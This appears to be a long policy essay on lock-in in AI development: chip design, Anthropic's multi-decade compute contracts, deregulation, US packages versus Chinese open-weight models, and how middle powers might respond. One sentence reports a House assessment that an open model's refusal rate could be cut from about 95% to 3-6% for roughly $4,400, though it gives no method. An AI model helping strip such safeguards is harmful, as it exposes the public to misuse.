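Today's AI chips could hold back new AI methods in the same way. Hooker estimated that a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, so manufacturers prefer methods they expect to last. Existing chips may have recently held back capsule networks, which were meant to fix weaknesses in standard image-recognition networks, such as their trouble with rotated objects. Capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word, could be at a disadvantage because chips are tuned to transformers.

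Hooker admits that the effect is hard to measure, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. The lock-in lasted for decades but was not permanent, since neural networks eventually displaced logic-based AI. A race could make such a delay more harmful by directing money towards methods that already work. If computing power keeps growing at its recent rate, an idea that takes five years to develop will have to compete with systems that use nearly 400 times as much computing power as today's.

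AI that does research could ease this problem or make it worse. It could test unusual ideas cheaply and write code that helps them run on existing chips. But AI is currently best at improving things when the results are already easy to measure, so at first it would probably speed up the mainstream approach most. China's chip shortage may unintentionally help other approaches survive by giving researchers a reason to use methods that need less computing power.

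### Contracts that run to 2045

AI companies also commit money years ahead. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it expected to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*). Eight days later, it raised the figure to $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*). About half falls before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the 12 months from 30 September 2026, and almost all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

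Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At that rate it would earn $68 billion a year, slightly less than it has promised to spend, and the full commitment would equal about 13 years of revenue. The company therefore has to keep growing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the computing power, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice.

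These contracts make a slowdown more expensive. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, about four times what it spent on serving customers. If a law capped the computing power used for research, Anthropic would have to find customers for the spare capacity or pay for idle chips. Dario Amodei has called for pacing frontier AI development, but his company needs rapid growth to pay for its contracts, and its new shareholders may be less patient.

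Amodei acknowledged part of this risk in December 2025, when he said that buying too little capacity could send customers to competitors and buying too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay. He said the company plans for growth near the bottom tenth of its range of forecasts.

The contracts don't tie Anthropic to one kind of model, because it can use the chips for any method that runs well on them. Its suppliers could also renegotiate if it couldn't pay. But it has pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business alone, so a default would hurt some of the country's largest companies. That would give the government a reason to avoid policies that might cause a default.

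### Rules that nobody writes

Governments make legal commitments too, often by deciding not to regulate. In *The Big AI State*, Chen (2026) describes how the Trump administration has told agencies to weaken environmental and permitting rules for data centres, tried to block state and local AI laws, and withdrawn guidance on harms such as algorithmic discrimination. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but it never took effect.

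Legislators can in theory reverse such decisions with a single vote, but that vote gets harder as an industry grows. A safety rule for a new product affects few people. Ten years later, the same rule could threaten pension funds that own AI shares, hospitals that rely on the product, and towns that collect taxes from data centres. In 1996, when the internet industry was tiny, Congress passed the law that shields websites from liability for most of their users' posts. The law survived for decades, even after both parties began to attack it.

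Chen argues that Washington is also becoming a partner of the industry. It reduces the financial risk of building data centres, opens foreign markets and takes shares in important suppliers. In August 2025, it agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. A government that owns part of a company can lose money by regulating it. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* similarly argues that politicians now use the race to justify subsidies, investments and export controls that benefit the dominant firms.

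Hasty regulation can also cause lock-in. A licensing law designed around today's largest models might protect the companies that already have licences and keep out a safer kind of AI that legislators hadn't imagined. This risk is a better reason to give AI laws an expiry date than to go without them.

### How dependence becomes power

A supplier has power over customers who cannot easily leave. In *States and Markets* (1988), the political economist Susan Strange distinguished between relational and structural power. Relational power is the ability to make others do something they would not otherwise do, while structural power is the ability to shape the system in which they must act. She argued that structural power comes from security, production, finance and knowledge.

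A country that supplied most of the world's AI would have structural power even if it never threatened anyone. Its companies would decide which requests the models refuse, how well they work in each language, and how much they cost. Foreign governments could complain, but they would have to accept what those companies offered.

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how governments use control over global networks against adversaries. Many of these networks run through a few hubs, and a government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off. One of the paper's main examples is SWIFT, a messaging system that banks use for international payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States used SWIFT data to trace terrorist funding. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European and American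 pressure.

AI has similar hubs. American export controls already apply to chips made in Taiwan and data centres abroad. Surveillance is also possible, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can usually see what its customers type, and a government with authority over that company may be able to demand the records.

Using this power tends to weaken it, because countries that fear being cut off look for other suppliers or build up their own, as China did with chips after 2022.

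Companies can gain power over their own governments in the same way. If an army or tax office depends on one developer's models, officials will find it harder to punish that developer or refuse its requests. A country could beat its foreign rival and still leave a few companies with power that voters never chose to give them.

### American packages and Chinese downloads

The United States and China are trying to become the world's AI supplier in different ways. A US executive order of July 2025 created a programme to export the whole American AI stack, from data centres to applications. Groups of companies propose complete packages, and the government can support the ones it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. China's most successful AI export is the open-weight model, which is free to download.

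The November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security and China committees compares these models to telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 another House committee warned that the equipment threatened American networks, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it.

The committees' Republican chairmen believe that China wants similar dependence in AI. They cite the State Council's call for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and note that researchers at a state academy wrote of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Leading Chinese developers have state support and are making heavy losses. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign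 access to its most advanced models.

American companies already use Chinese models widely. Over the year before the House report, these models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading open-model repository, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb runs the models on US servers and has paid Alibaba nothing.

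The evidence from DoorDash, an American food delivery company, doesn't fit the comparison with Huawei very well. DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 on each of 25 families of Chinese models that it had deployed. It told investigators that replacing one of them, embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but it could replace most of the others almost immediately. A few months of engineering is significant work, but much less than replacing equipment on thousands of cell towers.

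A Chinese developer also has less power over companies that have downloaded its model than the supplier of a full American package has over its customers.

| | American package | Chinese open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer gets | Chips, cloud services, models and applications | A model to run on its own or rented machines |
| What the supplier can withdraw | New chips, software updates and access to cloud services and models | New versions and support, but not existing copies |
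| What the supplier can see | Possibly everything sent to its servers | Usually nothing, if the customer runs the model itself |
| Hardest part to replace | Chips, software and skills | The model's place in larger systems |

A country that fears foreign pressure has a good reason to prefer open-weight models, wherever they come from. Customers who buy a full American package would depend on the US government's goodwill for years, but would also get more computing power and better models. China would gain similar leverage if it could export large numbers of chips with its models, but it can't yet make enough chips for itself.

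Another risk of open-weight models is harder to reverse, because customers can't replace a Chinese model they don't know they are using. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model on an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, but this became public only when an independent developer recognised it. The House chairmen therefore propose an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product.

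Once a model is published, nobody can take it back. Bot Mutiny cites an assessment in the House report that someone could cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent for an estimated $4,400. Attackers would still have this model even if Zhipu fixed the next version.

### Which layers are hard to change?

Supporters of moving fast reply that most of these commitments are temporary. Developers can replace models quickly, and chips soon become obsolete. Cloud companies typically write off their servers over about six years. At the recent rate of growth in computing power, today's AI chips will make up less than 3 per cent of the total in three years. A country could buy a different brand next time without giving up much.

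Software written for Nvidia's chips lasts much longer than the chips themselves. Nvidia released CUDA, its programming platform, in 2007, and AI developers have been writing code for it ever since. Their skills, like those of QWERTY typists, are harder to replace than the machines. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Huawei chips shows how hard switching can be.

| Layer | Time to switch | How sticky |
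|---|---|---|
| Models | Days to about six months | Low, unless hidden in other products |
| Chips | A few years | Moderate, because buyers replace them regularly |
| Programming tools and skills | Many years | High |
| Data centres and power supply | Decades | High for the site, low for the kind of AI |
| Long contracts | Up to 19 years | High for the company, moderate for the country |
| Laws | One vote in theory | Rises as the industry grows |
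| Research approach | Decades for neural networks | Probably high, but hard to measure |

The estimates for models rest on what a few companies told Congress, and the estimate for research rests on a single long episode. Replacing a model may also get harder as AI agents learn an employer's habits and keep years of records in a supplier's format.

People can undo even deep lock-in if they act together. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains that a track gauge (the distance between the rails) is more useful to a railway when more connecting railways use it. In 1886, railways in the American South agreed to change their gauge and moved the rails on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days. AI companies could similarly agree on common programming tools and data formats, but the dominant supplier would have little reason to join them unless customers or governments insisted.

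Critics who use lock-in to argue against haste have to accept that it can also be a reason to hurry, because a country that waits may be locked in by others. Anthropic argues that democracies have "only a limited period of time" to set the terms of the competition with China. Arthur's model partly supports the case for moving early, since ten early users greatly improve a technology's chances.

The reply is persuasive for chips, cloud services and programming tools, where an early supplier can keep its customers for years, but much less so for training new frontier models. American companies could slow their research and still sell chips and existing models abroad. Some customers would switch to Chinese models if American ones fell behind, but many could switch back within months. A country worried about foreign lock-in should care more about keeping its technology available, affordable and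 easy to use than about releasing the next model a few months sooner.

The choice of research approach matters most if AI takes over AI research. The systems in use when that happens would help choose and build their successors, and they might be best at improving systems like themselves. If so, extra time to compare approaches would be more useful before then than afterward.

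## What the argument means for countries other than the United States and China

For countries already behind in AI, the no-slowdown argument implies that they will never catch up if they stall while the United States and China speed up. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) applies this to the middle powers, countries such as France and Japan that have large economies and capable governments but no frontier AI. It describes a high risk of their "falling irretrievably behind" and depending permanently on the two leaders.

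In earlier technological revolutions, countries away from the frontier could adopt new inventions gradually and catch up. Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026), in *The AI Divide*, give the fullest reasons to expect AI to be different. They argue that the leaders' computing power, models and revenue reinforce one another. A country also can't stockpile AI as it can oil or weapons, because unless it has downloaded an open-weight model, its queries to frontier models run on somebody else's machines.

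In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly other countries can lose access to American AI models. Anthropic had offered its Mythos model to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign users of Mythos and Fable, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order, according to Brookings. In February, Winter-Levy and Leicht had written that a cut-off would do limited damage for now, because few hospitals, power grids or armies depended on frontier AI. The damage would be greater as countries adopt more of the technology.

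### Four things a country can fall behind in

A country can lack frontier models, computing power, productive uses for AI, or influence over the rules. It can lack some of these and still have others, as the European Union does.

| What a country may lack | Where the EU stands | How hard it is to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | One well-known developer, Mistral, far behind the leaders | Very hard to lead, much cheaper to follow |
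| Computing power | About 5 per cent of the world total | Years of building, mostly with American chips |
| Productive use | Strong industries, but slow adoption | Easiest, while foreign suppliers keep selling |
| Influence over rules | A large market and the first broad AI law | Easy to keep over products, hard to gain over research |

Using AI productively matters most for ordinary prosperity and depends least on being at the frontier. Open-weight models have recently been about four months behind the best closed ones, so a country with no AI developer can use models nearly as good as America's if it has the chips to run them. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers should focus on adapting AI to their governments and economies, where they can compete and even lead.

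The EU has started to make the same argument. On 30 November 2026, its special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, gave the European Commission a plan to put AI into key industries by 2030, with projects going from research to use in months rather than years. The plan is non-binding, according to The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026). Snabe said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the US and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). Such a short deadline is more useful for getting politicians' attention than as a forecast. Factories replace their machines over decades, and a manufacturer that starts using AI in 2029 can buy better models than one that starts in 2027.

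Europe has real but limited influence over the rules. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. But European law applies mainly when a company offers a model in Europe, so it has much less power over a company that keeps its strongest model for its own research. The EU is also not part of the AI dialogue that Trump and Xi set up in September.

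### How far behind Europe is

*AI Preparedness*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, says that Europe hosts 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power. *Europe's unbreakable dependency on American AI*, an opinion column in Brussels Signal, gives 5 to 10 per cent but cites no source. Using Stanford's world total, 5 per cent would be about 860,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what Huawei expects to make in 2026 alone. The EU produces about a sixth of the world's economic output, so its share of computing power is less than a third of its share of output.

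The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) promised to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and to build "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven of them, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. Five American technology companies may spend that total, about $35 billion, in 18 days at their 2026 rate. The Chinese news site Guancha, citing Politico, reported in November that the Commission had delayed the timetable twice because member states had not finished their budgets and paperwork.

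The first gigafactories should open around mid-2028. If all seven opened then, and each chip did the work of five H100s, they would add 3.5 million H100-equivalents. If the world total kept growing at its recent rate, it would reach about 340 million by then, and the gigafactories would supply about 1 per cent of it. Europe would need private companies to build many times more to keep its present share.

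Mistral, the French company that Europeans usually name as their answer to OpenAI, has partly shifted to renting out computing power and hosting other developers' models. It relies on Nvidia for chips and on Microsoft for money and customers. In October 2026 Ecosia, a Berlin search company that works with public bodies, replaced Mistral's models with better open ones, and its chief executive complained of repeated technical problems. One unhappy customer proves little, but it is a bad sign when a European company with public clients prefers not to buy from a European supplier.

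### Regulation, capital or electricity?

Critics often blame European regulation for the lag. In his 2024 report on competitiveness, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, blamed restrictive and inconsistent rules for many of Europe's problems. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU’s AI Power Play*, thinks fragmented markets, cautious investors and dependence on foreign cloud companies hold Europe back far more than regulation does. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have nearly 70 per cent of the European cloud market, while the largest European provider has 2 per cent.

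Pension funds are among the largest sources of long-term investment. According to CFG, their assets in 2022 equalled 32 per cent of GDP in the EU and 142 per cent in the United States. EU funds put 0.018 per cent of their assets into venture capital, and American funds put in 1.9 per cent, also according to CFG. Multiplying these figures shows that pension money in venture capital is worth about 0.006 per cent of GDP in the EU and 2.7 per cent in the United States, more than 400 times as much. European start-ups therefore look abroad for money, and about 30 per cent of the most valuable ones moved their headquarters out of Europe between 2008 and 2021.

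Electricity is another handicap for Europe, where energy costs two to three times as much as in the United States, according to *The smart second mover*, an essay Saa-Requejo co-wrote. European planning rules also make building data centres very slow.

Britain has left the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, but it still has no independent frontier developer, because Google bought its best laboratory, DeepMind, in 2014. Britain's case counts against the view that the AI Act explains Europe's lag. It also counts against the simplest version of the capital argument, because British pension assets are about as large as the country's GDP. A small home market, expensive energy and richer American buyers seem to be enough to keep a country out of frontier AI.

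The AI Act also explains little of Europe's lag in AI models, because Europe was far behind before the law existed and no company has yet had to meet its strictest duties. Those duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or controls a medical device. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies may have held back because they expected the duties, and Csernatoni accepts that Europe's reputation for strict rules puts off founders and investors. But delaying the duties by a year or so does little to improve that reputation, because they are still coming.

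The postponement should help companies that use AI more than companies that train it. It gives a hospital more time to try out a diagnostic system before it has to document everything, but it doesn't give a developer like Mistral more chips. Even the benefit to users is uncertain, because businesses also want to know whom to ask about the rules, and 16 of the 27 member states missed the deadline to name their AI regulators definitively.

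Regulation does hold Europe back through laws that have nothing to do with AI. Investors face 27 sets of insolvency and financial rules, and builders wait years for permits. Reforming these laws would do much more for European AI than weakening AI safety rules, but it is harder because every national government defends its own system.

### Building at home

France has tried hardest in Europe to build its own models. If Washington cut off access again, French companies could use Mistral's models instead, and France would keep engineers who know how to train and run large models. But it would still depend on American chips. Japan has the same problem with Noetra, a national project to build AI for robots and factories. The project is backed by 44 companies and organisations and plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

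A country can reverse part of this investment, because data centres can run other developers' models and engineers can change jobs, but it can't recover the money it spent training a model that nobody uses. Winter-Levy and Leicht warn of an expensive second tier, close to the frontier but never reaching it.

South Korea has done better than its size would suggest. Brookings reports that it produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. The government makes groups of companies compete for support, which is probably better than choosing one champion early.

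### Joining one side

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates plan to invest more than £100 billion in AI, and both made access to American chips a central subject of their talks with President Trump, according to Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026). OpenAI's Stargate project is building a data centre in Abu Dhabi. The Gulf states gain more computing power than they could ever have developed themselves, and could rent some of it to others. AGSI's *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI* proposes that European countries use Gulf data centres to reduce their dependence on their current suppliers.

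In return, the Gulf states need Washington's permission for each new generation of chips. If relations soured, they could keep the buildings, power stations and chips already installed, but Chinese suppliers couldn't replace the American ones, because China is short of chips itself. Britain has also moved close to the American industry, and in December 2025 the United States reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain in a dispute over food safety standards. The Gulf has more to bargain with than Britain, since it can offer money and cheap energy to companies that need a lot of both.

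### The smart second mover

Saa-Requejo argues in an essay that Europe should stop trying to catch up in foundation models and instead become a fast and demanding customer. Europe would still be late in building models, but its companies should adopt AI as quickly as they can, and its governments should make suppliers compete. The EU would require every model sold in Europe to work through standard connections, so that customers could change supplier without rebuilding their software. It would also require suppliers to let customers take their data with them. Europe did something similar when it forced banks to open their systems to other financial companies.

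AI suppliers might keep most of the profit from businesses that use their services. European hotels pay booking platforms fees of up to 30 per cent, and telephone companies carry data for American firms that earn far more from it. But Spotify and SAP built large European businesses on platforms they didn't own. A manufacturer with decades of data from its own machines is in a better position than a hotel, because a rival can't get that data by signing up to the same AI service.

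Winter-Levy and Leicht describe Malaysia as courting AI investment from both the United States and China. It is the nearest real example of a country dealing with both sides, although it competes for data centres as much as for software. This strategy keeps prices down and is the easiest to reverse, since the country never commits fully to either side. It works only while both sides tolerate it, and the US chip licensing rule of November 2026 already covers Malaysia.

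Keeping both suppliers is getting harder for diplomatic reasons as well. Pax Silica is an American-led group of 24 signatories that cooperate on chips, minerals and other supplies for AI. A draft State Department letter, seen by Reuters in August, said that members couldn't also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. The main target seems to be China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which Kazakhstan had joined as well as Pax Silica. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. *US-China AI Competition* (Hass, 2025) advises Southeast Asian countries not to side openly with either power, because doing so would leave them with fewer options and in more danger.

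The best strategy for other countries depends largely on what Winter-Levy and his Carnegie colleagues call the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives. While the gap is a few months, a country that follows the leaders gets nearly all of the benefit for a small part of the cost, and a national model is mainly insurance against losing access to foreign ones. If the gap grew to years and the leaders stopped selling their best models, shopping around for a supplier would be useless. Countries that supply something the leaders can't do without would then be in the best position.

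### Have latecomers caught up before?

South Korea's memory chips are the best-known case. Samsung decided to enter the main memory business in 1983, when American and Japanese companies were years ahead. It licensed a design from Micron, an American company, and kept building factories through slumps when its rivals cut back. Within about ten years it was the world's largest memory maker. Korean companies now lead in high-bandwidth memory, and American AI depends on them.

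Latecomers have overtaken early leaders in several industries. Taiwan began investing in semiconductors when the United States and Japan dominated the industry, and now makes almost every leading AI chip. In the nineteenth century, the United States and Germany overtook Britain in industries that Britain had started.

People remember these cases because they succeeded. Germany's Qimonda, another memory maker, became insolvent in 2009, and Japan's Elpida followed in 2012. Europe never caught up with American internet companies, and only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies are European. Countries can catch up, often within a decade or two, but they can also stay behind for a generation. Being behind for a long time is not the same as subordination, since Europe remained rich and mostly independent while it was behind on the internet.

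AI is in some ways easier to follow than memory chips. CFG puts the growth in the cost of training a frontier model at 2.4 times a year, and algorithmic efficiency roughly triples each year. As a share of what the leader pays for its newest model, the cost of training one that is some years behind is therefore about

1 ÷ (2.4 × 3)^years behind

By this estimate, staying one year behind the leader costs 14 per cent of what the leader spends, and staying two years behind costs 2 per cent. If the leader spent $10 billion, a follower would need $1.4 billion or about $190 million. The estimate leaves out failed experiments and assumes that better algorithms spread to everyone. Even so, a large European country could afford to stay a year or two behind indefinitely. It would have difficulty finding customers, though, because open-weight models only a few months behind are free.

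Recursive self-improvement could break this pattern. Brussels Signal argues that once AI improves itself, falling behind can mean "perpetual strategic subordination", and that the outcome will be decided within a few years. The column gives no evidence for so short a deadline, but the worry is reasonable. Korean companies hired good engineers at lower wages than their rivals paid, bought designs from abroad, and had a new chance to catch up every few years, when the industry moved to another generation of chips. If AI systems do the research, low wages no longer help, and a latecomer needs computing power, which it lacks. A leader that does all its own research also has less reason to license its technology.

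An essay in Forethought's newsletter describes a scenario in which the United States produces 99 per cent of world output after such a change. That is an extreme guess, well above Forethought's earlier figure of about 70 per cent. The essay advises American allies to help the United States beat China and to secure continued access to AI and military technology in return. It acknowledges that it is hard to see what Britain could do if Washington later broke the bargain.

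Countries that can't win the race have a different interest in its pace than the leaders do. A Brussels Signal column argues that Europe's only hope of building competitive models is a slowdown in American progress. The column refers to a slowdown from diminishing returns, but a limit agreed by the United States and China would also give followers time to catch up. For a country with no lead to protect, the argument against slowing down is a reason to adopt AI sooner, and perhaps to buy chips, but hardly a reason to want the two leaders to hurry.

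### Pooling computing power

The United States and China have 90 per cent of the world's computing power by Winter-Levy and Leicht's count, and about 82 per cent by Epoch AI's figures. The rest of the world therefore has 10 to 18 per cent, at least as much as China. American companies probably own much of that, and the remainder belongs to dozens of countries that each run their own projects. But if Chinese developers can stay within months of the frontier with a tenth of the world's chips, a group of allies with a similar amount might be able to as well.

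Anton Leicht has proposed that allied democracies build frontier models together, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed's summary of an interview with him. That is about $125 billion a year, or 18 per cent of what five American companies may spend in 2026. CFG wants a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, in which governments would share a very large computer for training models and for safety research. Brookings prefers a smaller plan in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would share the largest training runs and concentrate on AI for hospitals, railways, power grids and other uses where a buyer might refuse a Chinese controller at any price.

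Even that would cost several hundred billion dollars, and Brookings admits that the likely sources of public money could provide only tens of billions. Every member state must agree to new EU taxes or a change to the long-term budget. In November 2026 the computer scientist Yann LeCun, the economist Philippe Aghion and several company heads asked for money to be set aside for AI in the 2028 to 2034 budget (Euronews, *Europe cannot 'sleep through the AI revolution'*, 2026). But repayments on Europe's pandemic borrowing begin in the same budget.

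Governments could do more as customers. EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services. Committing 1 per cent of that to AI from members of a coalition would provide €20 billion a year, twice the public money in the whole gigafactory programme. Trade rules limit how far governments can favour particular suppliers, but allow exceptions for security.

Europe has tried joint projects before, with mixed results. Airbus was set up as a company with a budget and binding orders from airlines, and it became one of the world's two main aircraft makers. Gaia-X, a European project for shared cloud services, was run by an association with many committees, and nobody was responsible for delivering a product. It never produced a rival to Amazon or Microsoft. Member states are already competing over where the AI gigafactories will go, which looks more like Gaia-X. Japan and South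 Korea also have old disputes over technology and trust.

### Bargaining with the leaders

Some middle powers already supply things that the United States can't quickly replace. The Netherlands has ASML's chipmaking machines, and South Korea makes much of the memory used in AI chips. Winter-Levy and Leicht point out that this kind of leverage lasts because chipmakers continually need the supplier's parts and expertise. India's large stores of professional data are a weaker asset, since a company that has bought a copy doesn't need to buy it again.

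Using the leverage would be risky. ASML's machines contain American technology, so Washington claims authority over some of their exports, and it could respond to a threat by restricting chips or military help. Brookings advises against using these supplies as a weapon. They are mainly useful for deterring the United States from cutting other countries off. Several countries acting together would be harder to punish than the Netherlands alone.

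The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) rejects the whole approach in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*. She opposes Leicht's proposal that Europe combine its industrial data and skills with American frontier models, because she expects this to deepen American control. She has a point about data, which Europe can't take back once an American laboratory has trained on it. Her objection is weaker for machines and memory, because suppliers can keep selling these products without giving up the knowledge of how to make them.

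Middle powers could also provide independent checks that both the United States and China need. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, which announced about $10 million for research on the subject, suggests that they could test models and see whether countries were keeping an agreement. Both would find inspectors from countries such as Switzerland or Singapore easier to accept than each other's, provided those countries had enough engineers qualified to do the inspections.
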